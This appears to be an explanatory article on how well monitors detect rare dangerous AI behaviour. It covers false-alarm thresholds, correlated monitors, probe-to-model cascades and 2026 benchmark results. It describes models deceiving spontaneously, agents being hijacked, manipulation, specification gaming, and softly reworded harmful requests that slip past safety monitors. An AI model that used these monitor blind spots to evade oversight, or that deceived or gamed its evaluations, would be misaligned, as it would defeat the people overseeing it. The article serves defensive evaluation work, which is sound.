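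One method guarantees the false-alarm rate on average. Given n safe examples, it chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest false-alarm rate the user will accept. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next safe output as if it might be a false alarm. For ε = 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 safe examples, and with exactly 999 it allows no false alarms among them. But the guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples that the user might have drawn. With 999 examples and continuous scores, there is about a 37% chance that the threshold chosen has a true false-alarm rate above 0.1%.

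The other method calculates an upper confidence limit for the false-alarm rate at each threshold, using a confidence level set by the user, and chooses the most sensitive threshold whose limit is at most ε. At 95% confidence and ε = 0.1%, this again takes about 3,000 safe examples with no false alarms. The threshold is usually stricter and catches fewer cases, but the user can rely on the particular threshold chosen rather than on an average. Schirmer and colleagues recommend this method when a single violation would have serious consequences and enough examples are available.

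They tested both methods on mathematics problems and on attempts to draw harmful answers out of language models. Both kept false alarms within the guaranteed limits, and a single threshold performed about as well as more complicated statistical monitors while raising the alarm earlier. Detection depended far more on the verifier than on the choice of method. The monitor caught nearly all of one set of harmful outputs with a verifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in a set of adversarial conversations with a general-purpose safety classifier. On the mathematics problems, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a specialised verifier caught more than 90% of wrong answers, while the writing model's own word probabilities caught about half. The target false-alarm rates for this comparison ranged from 5% to 50%, far above the 0.1% or so that screening for rare dangers may need.

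A company can instead use the same methods to limit the miss rate, with unsafe examples in place of safe ones. The average guarantee requires at least 19 unsafe examples to limit misses to 5%, and these may be hard to collect when the outcome is rare. The company also has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results, which was high in the mathematics tests when the miss rate was low.

Either guarantee holds only if the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will screen. A company that calibrated on last month's transcripts and then gave its agents new tools would have to calibrate again. A limit on false alarms also does not limit how many dangerous cases the monitor misses. Measure B could meet a guaranteed false-positive rate of 0.1% and still miss more than 99 of the 100 dangerous transcripts.

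## Combining weak measures and checking flags in stages

No threshold makes measure B a good screen by itself. But if a company has several measures about as weak as B, it can add their scores together and set one threshold on the total. If it has an accurate check that is too slow to run on every transcript, it can use a faster measure to choose which transcripts to check. How well either method works depends on whether the measures or checks make mistakes on different transcripts.

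### Adding up independent scores

Suppose each of n measures has a separation of d, and the company adds up the n scores of every transcript. The mean total for dangerous transcripts is then nd higher than the mean total for harmless ones. If the scores within each group are independent, their variances add up to n, so the total has a standard deviation of √n. Dividing nd by √n gives

pooled separation = d√n

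Four measures combined therefore have only twice the separation of one. Three copies of measure B raise the detection rate at 5% false positives from 15% to 27%, and ten copies raise it to 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 17 copies, and matching measure A takes 25.

Wald, Morris and Rish (2005), in *The efficacy of combining several risk factors as a screening test*, did this calculation for heart disease. Cholesterol and blood pressure each detect about 15% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate, much as B does. Three such risk factors would detect 28% of cases and five would detect 39%, but reaching 80% would take 15 or 20. They called this impractical because the known risk factors were too few and too weakly associated with the disease. The estimate of 15 or 20 is also optimistic because it assumes the risk factors are independent. Heavier people, for instance, tend to have both higher blood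 pressure and higher cholesterol.

Pooling has worked well in prenatal screening for Down's syndrome, which combines the mother's age, substances in her blood and an ultrasound measurement of the fetus's neck. Spaggiari, Czerkiewicz and colleagues (2015) studied 117,126 pregnancies, 274 of them affected. The full combination found 87% of the affected pregnancies at a 2.2% false-positive rate. Without the ultrasound measurement, it found 82% at a 10% false-positive rate. In the bell-curve model, the separation is about 3.1 with the ultrasound, slightly above measure A, and about 2.2 without it, well below measure A. A few fairly strong measures of different things achieved what Wald and his co-authors thought was out of reach for heart disease.

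Simply adding scores works well when the measures are about equally good. If the company added B's score to A's, the separation would fall from 3 to (3 + 0.6)/√2, or 2.5, and detection would fall from 91% to 82%. For independent bell-curve scores, the best weights are proportional to the separations, so A should count five times as much as B. This raises the combined separation to √(3² + 0.6²), or 3.06, and the company finds about one more dangerous transcript than with A alone.

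*Combining several screening tests* gives the general rule of ranking cases by the probability of the outcome given all the measures. No other way of combining the same measures has a higher detection rate at any false-positive rate. That probability is hard to estimate when the outcome is rare. With only a few dozen known dangerous transcripts, a company might do worse by fitting a separate weight to each of 17 similar measures than by adding them up.

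### When measures share their errors

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the scores of any two measures correlate at ρ (rho) within each group, so that a harmless transcript that looks suspicious on one tends to look suspicious on the others. The variance of the total rises from n to n(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and

pooled separation = d√(n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The fraction under the root is the number of independent measures that the n correlated ones are worth. As n grows it approaches 1/ρ, so the pooled separation can never exceed d/√ρ. With ρ = 0.2, any number of copies of B is worth at most five independent ones:

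| Copies of measure B | Detection if independent | Detection if ρ = 0.2 | Detection if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 27% | 22% | 18% |
| 5 | 38% | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 17 | 80% | 33% | 21% |
| No limit | 100% | 38% | 21% |

All the rates are at 5% false positives. The last column also applies to the earlier case of averaging many runs of a noisy monitor, since two runs correlate at 0.5 if half the variance in their scores is random.

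Shared errors can also make a weak measure useless when combined with a strong one. When A and B correlate at ρ, the best weight for B is proportional to 0.6 − 3ρ. At ρ = 0.2 that weight is zero, so B adds nothing to A, although B would still be of some use to a company without A.

AI monitors can make the same errors for several reasons. Their developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes use one model's judgements as training data for another. The monitors may also apply the same written policy to the same transcript, so if the transcript contains no evidence of a dangerous action, they will all miss the action.

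*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine language models from seven developers overlapped. The models judged the logical relation between pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had labelled. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by the formula above makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority vote.

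*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provide as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2. Judges that differed in model family, prompt style or training seed still shared errors, so buying monitors from several developers may help less than expected.

Neither of these studies was about dangerous behaviour. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven safety monitors on 344 harmful requests that a language model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With each monitor's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best monitor missed 153 of the 344. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs missed requests together more often than independent monitors would. When a pair was limited to the same 1% in total, flagging whatever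 either monitor flagged never beat the best monitor alone. Combining all seven under that limit missed 184, more than the best monitor alone. Karne's explanation is that the monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, as the model they protect does. The 344 requests are a hard set, since the model had misjudged them, but a monitor is also most needed for requests like these.

Measures that use different kinds of information should overlap less. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with two smaller, separate language models that Anthropic had trained to recognise harmful exchanges. On attempts to get past the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with the two models' scores than those did with each other.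 Averaging the probe's scores with one model's scores stopped more attacks than averaging the two models' scores, even though the probe needed almost no extra computation. However, three of Karne's seven monitors also read activations, and the combination still performed poorly.

### A second check on flagged transcripts

A company can apply a better check to the transcripts that a cheap measure flags, instead of adding scores. Suppose it runs measure A at a 5% false-positive rate and passes the 5,086 flagged transcripts to a reviewer who recognises 90% of dangerous transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If the reviewer's errors are independent of A's, the reviewer flags 82 of the 91 dangerous transcripts and 100 of the 4,995 harmless ones. Precision rises from 1.8% to 45%, but detection falls from 91% to 82%.

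The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The reviewer's likelihood ratio is 90%/2%, or 45, so the odds rise from 1:55 after A's flag to 45:55.

Requiring both flags is an AND rule. Under an OR rule, the company would act on a transcript if either A or the reviewer flagged it:

| Rule | Dangerous flagged, of 100 | Harmless flagged | Precision | Transcripts the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
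| A alone | 91 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0 |
| Reviewer alone | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% | 100,000 |
| Both (AND) | 82 | 100 | 45% | 5,086 |
| Either (OR) | 99 | 6,893 | 1.4% | 94,914 |

The OR rule misses only one dangerous transcript, but it saves almost no work because the reviewer still has to read everything that A passes. The AND rule cuts the reading by 95% and has by far the best precision. Using A alone with a stricter threshold would be a poor substitute, because at a threshold that raises 100 false flags, A catches only 46 dangerous transcripts.

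Under an AND rule, the reviewer can't recover a transcript that the first measure missed, so the first threshold should usually be lenient. Doubling A's false-positive rate to 10% would raise final detection to 86%, but it would also double the reading and lower precision to 30%. If B replaced A at a 5% false-positive rate, 13 dangerous transcripts and 100 harmless ones would remain after review. B flags only 15 dangerous transcripts, so even a perfect reviewer couldn't confirm more than 15.

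The calculation is sensitive to the assumption that A and the reviewer make errors independently. A harmless transcript that A flags probably contains something odd, such as an agent deleting files on request, and the reviewer may find it odd too. If the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the harmless transcripts that A flags, but still only 2% of all harmless transcripts, precision is 14% rather than 45%. The company should therefore measure the reviewer's false-positive rate on transcripts that A has flagged. Shared errors reduce detection less, since the blatant cases that A catches are likely to be easy for the reviewer too.

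Doctors who screen children for early type 1 diabetes choose a second test that avoids repeating the first test's errors. Bonifacio and Ziegler (2025), in *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection*, give the example of an antibody test that detects 90% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. If 0.4% of children have the condition, only 27% of positive results are correct. Bonifacio and Ziegler recommend checking a positive result with a different type of test, because some false positives come from stray signals that probably affect only one type. Repeating the same test might pick up the same signal again.

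A diagnosis requires at least two kinds of antibody, confirmed by two different tests and then again in a second blood sample, which guards against a mislabelled or mishandled tube. Screening along these lines in Bavaria diagnosed 569 of 203,354 children, or 0.28%. Some have questioned whether the second type of test is needed.

Bonifacio and Ziegler suggest using OR rules in the same kind of programme, for early criteria that each miss many cases. For instance, few of the children at risk have a parent or sibling with type 1 diabetes. Selecting children who have either such a relative or a high genetic score identifies many more of them, and the antibody tests can then remove most of the false positives.

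### Probes that pass cases to a language model

AI companies use the same arrangement, which engineers call a cascade, to save computation. If the first stage uses a fraction c of the second stage's compute per case and passes on a fraction e of cases, the cascade uses (c + e) times the compute needed to run the second stage on every case. Probes suit the first stage because they read activations that the monitored model has already computed, so c is close to zero.

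McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of such conversations and the best language model detected 55%. The researchers also tested a cascade, which sent the conversations the probe was least sure about to a language model and averaged the two scores. The cascade typically matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the computation, but it did not improve on the strongest language model.

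In that study, half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so McKenzie and colleagues could treat conversations with middling scores as the uncertain ones. When 1 transcript in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the invented example, a transcript with a middling score is almost certainly harmless, so a company would need to send the reviewer the highest-scoring transcripts instead.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade of this kind that Anthropic tried on live traffic for a month in December 2025. A probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates suspicious ones to a separate language model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the language model's, so the probe's evidence still counts at the second stage. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, close to the 5.1% in the example above, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used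 about a fortieth as much compute as the company's earlier classifier running on every exchange. Escalating only 5.5% of exchanges accounts for at most an 18-fold reduction, and the rest came from a second stage that needed less compute.

The trial could not measure what share of harmful exchanges the system detected, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained. To assess detection, Anthropic relied on people hired to attack the system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate among the four systems Anthropic compared.

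Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report a similar result from Google DeepMind for requests to help with cyberattacks. Their cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. It sent fewer than one case in ten to Flash, and had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The cost saving is clear, but the margins of error were wide enough that the cascade's advantage in accuracy is uncertain.

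A cascade can also cost more than using the larger model alone. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested cascades on routine automated decisions rather than danger monitoring. In one cascade, the first-stage model forwarded 56% of its decisions, and the cascade cost 8% more than using a hosted model for all of them, with no gain in accuracy. On another task, the first stage forwarded 30%, and the cascade matched the larger model's accuracy at 37% of the cost.

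### Reviewers who seldom see a true case

If a person does the second-stage check, their detection rate may depend on the base rate. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it in searches for road hazards, items in baggage, breast cancers and skin lesions.

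Experience doesn't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in routine work than in that session. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

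People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop looking sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, searchers who seldom find anything inspect less of each image before deciding that it contains no target. They may also demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse this as a shift in the searcher's criterion, or threshold, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Some shift is reasonable, because the best threshold rises as the outcome gets rarer. But a company that set its first stage assuming reviewers catch 90% of dangerous transcripts will catch fewer than it planned.

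In the two-stage example, 1.8% of the transcripts that reach the reviewer are dangerous, a much smaller share than in a balanced test set. If the reviewer's threshold becomes strict enough to lower detection from 90% to 70%, the false-positive rate in the bell-curve model falls from 2% to about 0.25%. The reviewer then confirms 64 dangerous transcripts instead of 82, and 12 harmless ones instead of 100. Precision rises from 45% to 84%, so a manager who looked only at confirmed cases would think the reviewer had improved.

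A good first stage should reduce the problem by raising the share of dangerous transcripts among those reviewers read, which would be only one in a thousand if they read them all. Other remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers among the images did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

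A language model that reads each transcript in a separate call has no memory of the previous ones, so its threshold can't drift in this way. A company can at least measure the drift in human reviewers by inserting known dangerous transcripts among the flagged ones, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If reviewers find 45 of 50, their detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%, provided the inserted transcripts are as hard to recognise as real ones.

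## How well detectors of dangerous AI behaviour work when the behaviour is rare

Measures A and B are invented, so the company in the example knows exactly how well they work. A real company has to rely on published tests of its detectors, and in most of those tests misbehaviour is common and staged by researchers. Several studies from 2026 give enough detail to work out how well detectors would work if only one transcript in 1,000 were dangerous.

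### What the detectors observe

Researchers have mainly tested probes, language-model judges and classifiers of tool-call records. None of these observes danger itself.

A probe reads the activations inside a model, and its score is meant to indicate something like lying or recognising a harmful request. But researchers train a probe only to tell two sets of examples apart, and it can use any difference between them. If they told a model to lie in one set and to be honest in the other, the probe may respond to the instruction rather than the lie. The activations may also come from a different model than the one under suspicion. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents under pressure, replayed sessions by Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model. Its probe can pick up signs of deception in the text of a session, but it does not measure what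 happened inside Gemini.

A language-model judge reads a transcript, sometimes including the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted, and decides whether the agent misbehaved. Often the same text can be read as either innocent or guilty. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) point out in *Unknown Unknowns* that the line between helpful persuasion and manipulation depends on the user and the situation. They read one judge's reasoning and found that it often explained away manipulative answers as benign.

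A tool-call classifier is meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an agent, using the record of which tools the agent called, in what order and with what results. But a hijacked agent that forwards a file makes the same call as an agent whose user asked it to.

### A probe with the same AUROC as measure A

The *AgentDecept* probe for falsification has an AUROC of 0.979, almost the same as measure A's 0.98. At strict thresholds the two perform very differently:

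| False-positive rate | Detected by the *AgentDecept* probe | Detected by measure A |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57% | 83% |
| 1% | 19% | 75% |

The bell-curve model badly overestimates how well this probe performs at the thresholds that rare outcomes require. At a base rate of 0.1%, tightening the threshold would lower precision from 2.8% to 1.9%, because the stricter threshold halves the false flags but loses two thirds of the true ones.

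The sample may include only 37 deceptive sessions, since the two percentages match 21 and 7 out of 37. If so, the true detection rate at the stricter threshold could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%, and even 34% is less than half of measure A's rate. The false-positive rates are also per turn, so the share of harmless sessions flagged could be much higher. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 2% rate per turn would mean flagging about a third of harmless 20-turn sessions.

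### Hijacked agents and look-alike sessions

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal sessions, the share of abnormal sessions ranged from 16% to 86%. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six reported no test on data from a second source.

They then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. One detector used only general features of behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' replies. Another added counts of how often the agent called each tool. A small neural network processed the calls in sequence, and a text classifier used every word in the session. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that needs no training. It uses a language model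 to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It flags the session if the model judges that any action does.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
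| Call sequence | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76% | no false flags in 825 | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5% |

The detector that uses behaviour and tool counts has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of sessions were attacked, precision would be 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts for every true one, and analysts would still have to open nearly a fifth of all sessions.

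Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions are like. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is therefore 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. Making attacks three times rarer would lower precision by about as much. A company whose agents routinely move money or delete files probably has many hard negatives, so a test set of simple office tasks would overstate the detector's precision for that company.

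The text classifier's apparent success came mostly from learning the phrasing of the program that wrote AgentDrift. For instance, the term "2026" occurs in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions in the training data and 5% of the attacked ones. The clues were spread over so many words that removing names or digits made almost no difference.

### New tools and new data

Agents acquire new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of tool names from the detectors at test time. When every tool was familiar, the call-sequence detector ranked sessions best and the behaviour-only detector worst. Once about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools, the call-sequence detector had lost its advantage. When all of them did, the order was reversed, with an AUROC of 0.674 for the call-sequence detector, 0.787 for the detector using behaviour and tool counts, and still 0.830 for the behaviour-only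 detector, which never used tool names.

False alarms also rose, from 4.5% to 74% for the call-sequence detector and from 19% to 66% for the one with tool counts. The training data contained no unknown tools, so the effect of one on the detectors' output was arbitrary, and it happened to make them more likely to label a session an attack. When the researchers held out a whole domain along with all its tools, the tool-count part of the formula added the same constant to every session's score. This multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven, whatever the agent had done.

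The researchers found a simple fix for this problem. They randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names in the training data with an "unknown" marker, which kept the call-sequence detector's false-positive rate between 5% and 7% at every level of familiarity. Thresholds could still fail for other reasons. Another detector, which represents tool names by their meaning and so has no unknown inputs, had a false-positive rate of 0.1% on familiar domains but 10.6% on web browsing when that domain was unfamiliar. In banking, missed attacks were a bigger problem than false alarms, as the detector found only 35% of the attacks.

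Changing the benchmark hurt performance more. The researchers tested detectors trained on AgentDrift on 2,294 hijacked and 392 normal runs of commercial models recorded in AgentDojo. None ranked these runs better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The detector with tool counts flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the normal ones. Detectors of the same designs reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs, so the runs themselves were not too hard to classify. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, models and definitions of a successful attack, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

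AlignmentCheck did transfer to AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93 using either language model. This may be because it checks whether an action serves the user's request, which is a more direct sign of hijacking than tool counts or stock phrases. But Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the score may be inflated.

Good ranking still didn't produce reliable alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of normal ones, for a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of normal ones, for a precision of 32% at the same attack rate. The 3.8% figure is based on about 15 flagged runs, and the interval for precision is 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Claude flagged 31% of the harmless sessions.

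Whether some of these flags are false depends partly on how a false flag is defined. Abbasi and colleagues scored failed hijacking attempts separately from normal runs, and AlignmentCheck with Claude flagged only 6% of the failed attempts. That low rate suits someone who wants to know which agents an attacker hijacked. A security team that wants to know who is attacking it might prefer the text classifier trained on AgentDojo, which flagged 31%.

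### Language-model judges

Srivastav and colleagues tested judges on ten kinds of covert influence, including hidden advertising, false claims of consensus and emotional manipulation. They set up two small models to show these behaviours openly in half of their answers to 4,000 prompts. In one test, the judge knew only that it should look for manipulation of some kind. The last two columns below follow from the error rates that the researchers report:

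| Judge | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% base rate | Separation in the bell-curve model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 0.15% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 0.4% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 0.7% | 1.9 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 60% | 4% | 1.5% | 2.0 |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 1.6% | 1.8 |

The researchers describe Claude Opus 4 and o3 as having opposite weaknesses, with one flagging too much and the other missing too much. But their separations are nearly the same, so most of the difference lies in how much evidence each requires before it answers yes. This is approximate because the rates are averages over ten kinds of influence. A company could choose the threshold itself by asking a judge for a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer.

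Telling GPT-4.1 which kind of influence to look for raised its separation from 1.7 to about 2.5, with a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Giving it all ten definitions raised the separation only to 1.9. Running a separate judge for each kind would produce more false alarms, and if the ten judges' false alarms were independent, 65% of harmless answers would get at least one flag.

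Srivastav and colleagues regard their test as a best case, because the manipulation was overt and confined to single answers. However, some of the judge's recorded errors may have been correct, because an answer can contain a kind of influence other than the one the researchers planted, and flagging it could be scored as an error.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models on 3,010 examples, half of which showed misbehaviour. The misbehaviour included safety violations such as insecure code, answers that agree with a user's wrong suggestion, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms. The study assumes no base rate, but if 0.1% of cases were misbehaviour, Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be only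 0.24%.

Changing the prompt had much the same effect as moving a threshold:

| Prompt given to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Missed | False alarms | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict only | 15% | 36% | 1.4 |
| Quote evidence as well | 7% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Verdict, after labelled examples | 11% | 46% | 1.3 |

Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise misbehaviour. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate on similar examples from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. Training on all 153,581 of the team's examples still left that rate at 70%, above the 49% with no training. Like the hijack detectors, the trained monitor did well only on the kinds of examples it had seen.

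*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task. Some of its 1,000 records of multi-step work lead up to an unethical act, and the monitor sees only the steps before that act. The paper assumes a base rate of 8%, based on the share of user queries that are malicious, and acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave. To count as informative, a monitor must miss no more than 25% of the unethical records and have a precision of at least 70%.

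None of the seven monitors in that comparison met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical records, but its precision was 35%. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest, missing 27% with a precision of 89%. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, so its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be about 9%. GPT-5.4 missed 31% and had a precision of 100%, so it presumably raised no false flags in the sample. Even with no false flags in 1,000 harmless records, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, and its precision at a base rate of 0.1% as low as 19%.

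### A harm monitor that repeats the model's own judgement

A monitor is most useful when it catches the model's own mistakes. Latent Guard, a monitor published in 2025, reads a model's activations to recognise harmful requests, including ones the model goes on to answer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 ways of reading activations, including Latent Guard and many variants of it, on 15 open models. On prompts like those in the training data, every monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the researchers reworded harmful requests to sound innocent and harmless ones to sound alarming, the original Latent Guard's median AUROC fell to 0.62.

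Their main comparison treats the model's own refusals as a detector. The models typically refused 32% of the harmful reworded prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers then set each monitor's threshold to raise as many false alarms as the model's refusals did:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 24% |
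| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 32% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Classifier of sentence meanings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

The monitor catches the most when it reads the activations just before the reply, but by then they largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse. It would therefore help least with requests the model is entirely willing to answer. This fits Karne's explanation of why seven other monitors missed softly worded requests, which is that monitors and models respond to the same blunt wording. Part of the monitor's advantage over the model's own refusals comes from how the researchers identified refusals, which was by searching for stock phrases. When they checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

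This study is about harmful requests from users rather than misbehaviour by a model, and it does not assume a base rate. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 1% of the requests flagged by the best monitor in the table would be harmful.

### Why staged misbehaviour can be easier to detect

Most of these tests rely on misbehaviour that researchers produced themselves, by instructing a model, planting a cue or writing a simulation. This can greatly affect the results. The lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) almost perfectly separated truthful answers from lies that a model told on instruction. But it flagged 9% of the lies that a model with 8 billion parameters told without instruction, and 2% of those told by a model with 70 billion.

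A single overall detection rate would have hidden this, because only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive answers were spontaneous. A detector that caught every instructed lie and 2% of the spontaneous ones would have an overall detection rate of 96%. The paper doesn't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. That is reasonable, but if a company never tells its agents to lie, all the lies it needs to detect will be spontaneous.

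Probes trained on instructed lies partly transfer to spontaneous deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on models told to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceived on its own, such as by concealing insider trading. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested transfer in both directions on Llama 3.1 70B. A probe trained on spontaneous deception recognised instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed deception recognised spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

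In the bell-curve model, that seemingly small difference cuts the detection rate at 1% false positives from 73% to 36%. Probes that had to name the type of deception did much worse. After training on instructed examples, they correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves fainter traces, so a probe that has learned to find them can also find the more obvious traces of instructed deception. Another possible reason is that the spontaneous examples had noisier labels, which may have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting. The study tested only one model and used another language model to label which spontaneous answers were deceptive.

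The wording of simulated misbehaviour can also make it easier to detect. In the first version of *PreAct-Bench*, the steps leading to an unethical act contained phrases such as "frame as" and "presented as", which made them sound more sinister than the ethical ones. Its creators replaced these phrases with neutral wording. Selecting only clear examples also makes test cases easier. Yang and colleagues kept an example of specification gaming only if two experts agreed on it and a clear harmless counterpart existed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the doubtful cases that a reviewer of real transcripts would have to decide.

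Some staged tests are no easier than real work. *PreAct-Bench*, for example, hides the unethical act itself, which a company reviewing finished sessions could see.

### Acting on flags or using them to direct review

If each detector kept its published error rates on the 100,000 transcripts in the example, the company would get these results:

| Detector and test data | Dangerous flagged, of 100 | Harmless flagged, of 99,900 | Precision | Lift |
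|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B on *PreAct-Bench* | 73 | 770 | 9% | 87 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude on AgentDojo | 88 | 3,800 | 2.3% | 23 |
| o3 on hidden intentions | 48 | 3,000 | 1.6% | 16 |
| Call-sequence detector on AgentDrift | 68 | 4,500 | 1.5% | 15 |
| Latent Guard before the reply, on reworded prompts | 44 | 4,500 | 1.0% | 10 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude on AgentDrift | 87 | 31,300 | 0.3% | 3 |
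| Gemini 2.5 Flash on *AutoMonitor-Bench* | 85 | 36,000 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Tool-count detector trained on AgentDrift, on AgentDojo | 23 | 22,400 | 0.1% | 1 |

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot reliably identify covert influence when it is rare, and the precision column supports this. A company that suspended an agent or a customer because of a flag alone would be wrong more than nine times in ten with any detector in the table. GPT-5.4 on *PreAct-Bench* and two detectors on AgentDrift (the full-text classifier and the one that represents tool names by their meaning) are not in the table and might do better on data like their test sets. But neither AgentDrift detector ranked AgentDojo runs better than chance.

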